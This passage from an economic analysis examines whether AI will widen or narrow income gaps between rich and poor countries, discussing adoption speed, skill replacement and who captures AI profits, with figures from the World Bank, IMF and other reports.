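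The World Bank's comparison of a decade with a century cannot plausibly apply to total income. If a country's income per person grows by 1 per cent a year, it will be 2.7 times as high after a century. Reaching that level in a decade would require growth of 10.5 per cent a year. The Bank itself expects AI to raise productivity much less in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at current levels. The claim is more convincing for particular services, such as a first medical opinion.

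### How quickly poorer countries adopt AI

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about speed. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives a discouraging precedent. In 1800, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali. The ratio is now about 25 to 1, even though the technologies of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached the whole world.

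Countries have adopted more recent inventions with shorter delays, according to research by Diego Comin and co-authors that the BIS economists cite. The World Bank says AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did. If that is right, the central scenario of Filippucci and colleagues assumes adoption that is too slow, though faster adoption in rich countries would also raise those countries' gains.

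If AI makes the leading countries grow much faster, even a short delay can leave a poorer country with a much lower income than theirs. This could happen to a country that does everything the leader does, but ten years later.

| Leader's growth per year | Leader's advantage from a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 22% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 5% | 63% |

The second row adds the boost of half a percentage point that Georgieva considers possible. In the last row, the follower would have to cut its delay to about four years to keep the gap at 22 per cent. A poorer country could therefore adopt AI faster than it adopted any earlier technology and still fall further behind.

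### Whether AI replaces skill or spreads it

Alonso and colleagues project a widening income gap between countries because they assume that machines replace workers. The World Bank assumes instead that machines make less skilled workers more capable, so it expects poorer countries to catch up. The trials support both possibilities. AI helped less educated Argentines most on a well-defined task, but its business advice seems to have hurt the weaker Kenyan firms.

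An AI model could raise the value of workers with little training as long as a person still has to examine the patient or check the figures. Once the model can do the whole job, a clinic or bank may no longer need them. Poor countries would then get cheaper medical advice or accounting, but could lose the jobs that AI had recently opened up. A country with few such workers and many people who go without the service might still gain overall, while a country that exports the service would be much more likely to lose.

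### Who keeps the profits

A country's gain also depends on how much it pays for AI. If AI saves firms in a poor country $100 million a year and they pay a foreign provider $40 million for it, the country keeps $60 million. If competition from open-weight models cuts the bill to $10 million, the country keeps $90 million and the provider's country earns $30 million less. Cheaper AI can therefore narrow the income gap between countries even if the number of users stays the same.

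People who expect poor countries to catch up therefore rely heavily on continued competition. The World Bank warns that this competition may not last, because the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Running an open model also requires chips or rented computing power, which most poor countries have to buy from abroad.

Governments in leading countries may not want AI to become a cheap commodity. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which widened the income gap between industrial countries and the rest, and describes a policy of American dominance through technology exports. These exports could give poorer countries better access to AI while sending more of the profits to the United States. The IMF's model would include the gains from better access but not the profits sent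 abroad, because it has no foreign ownership.
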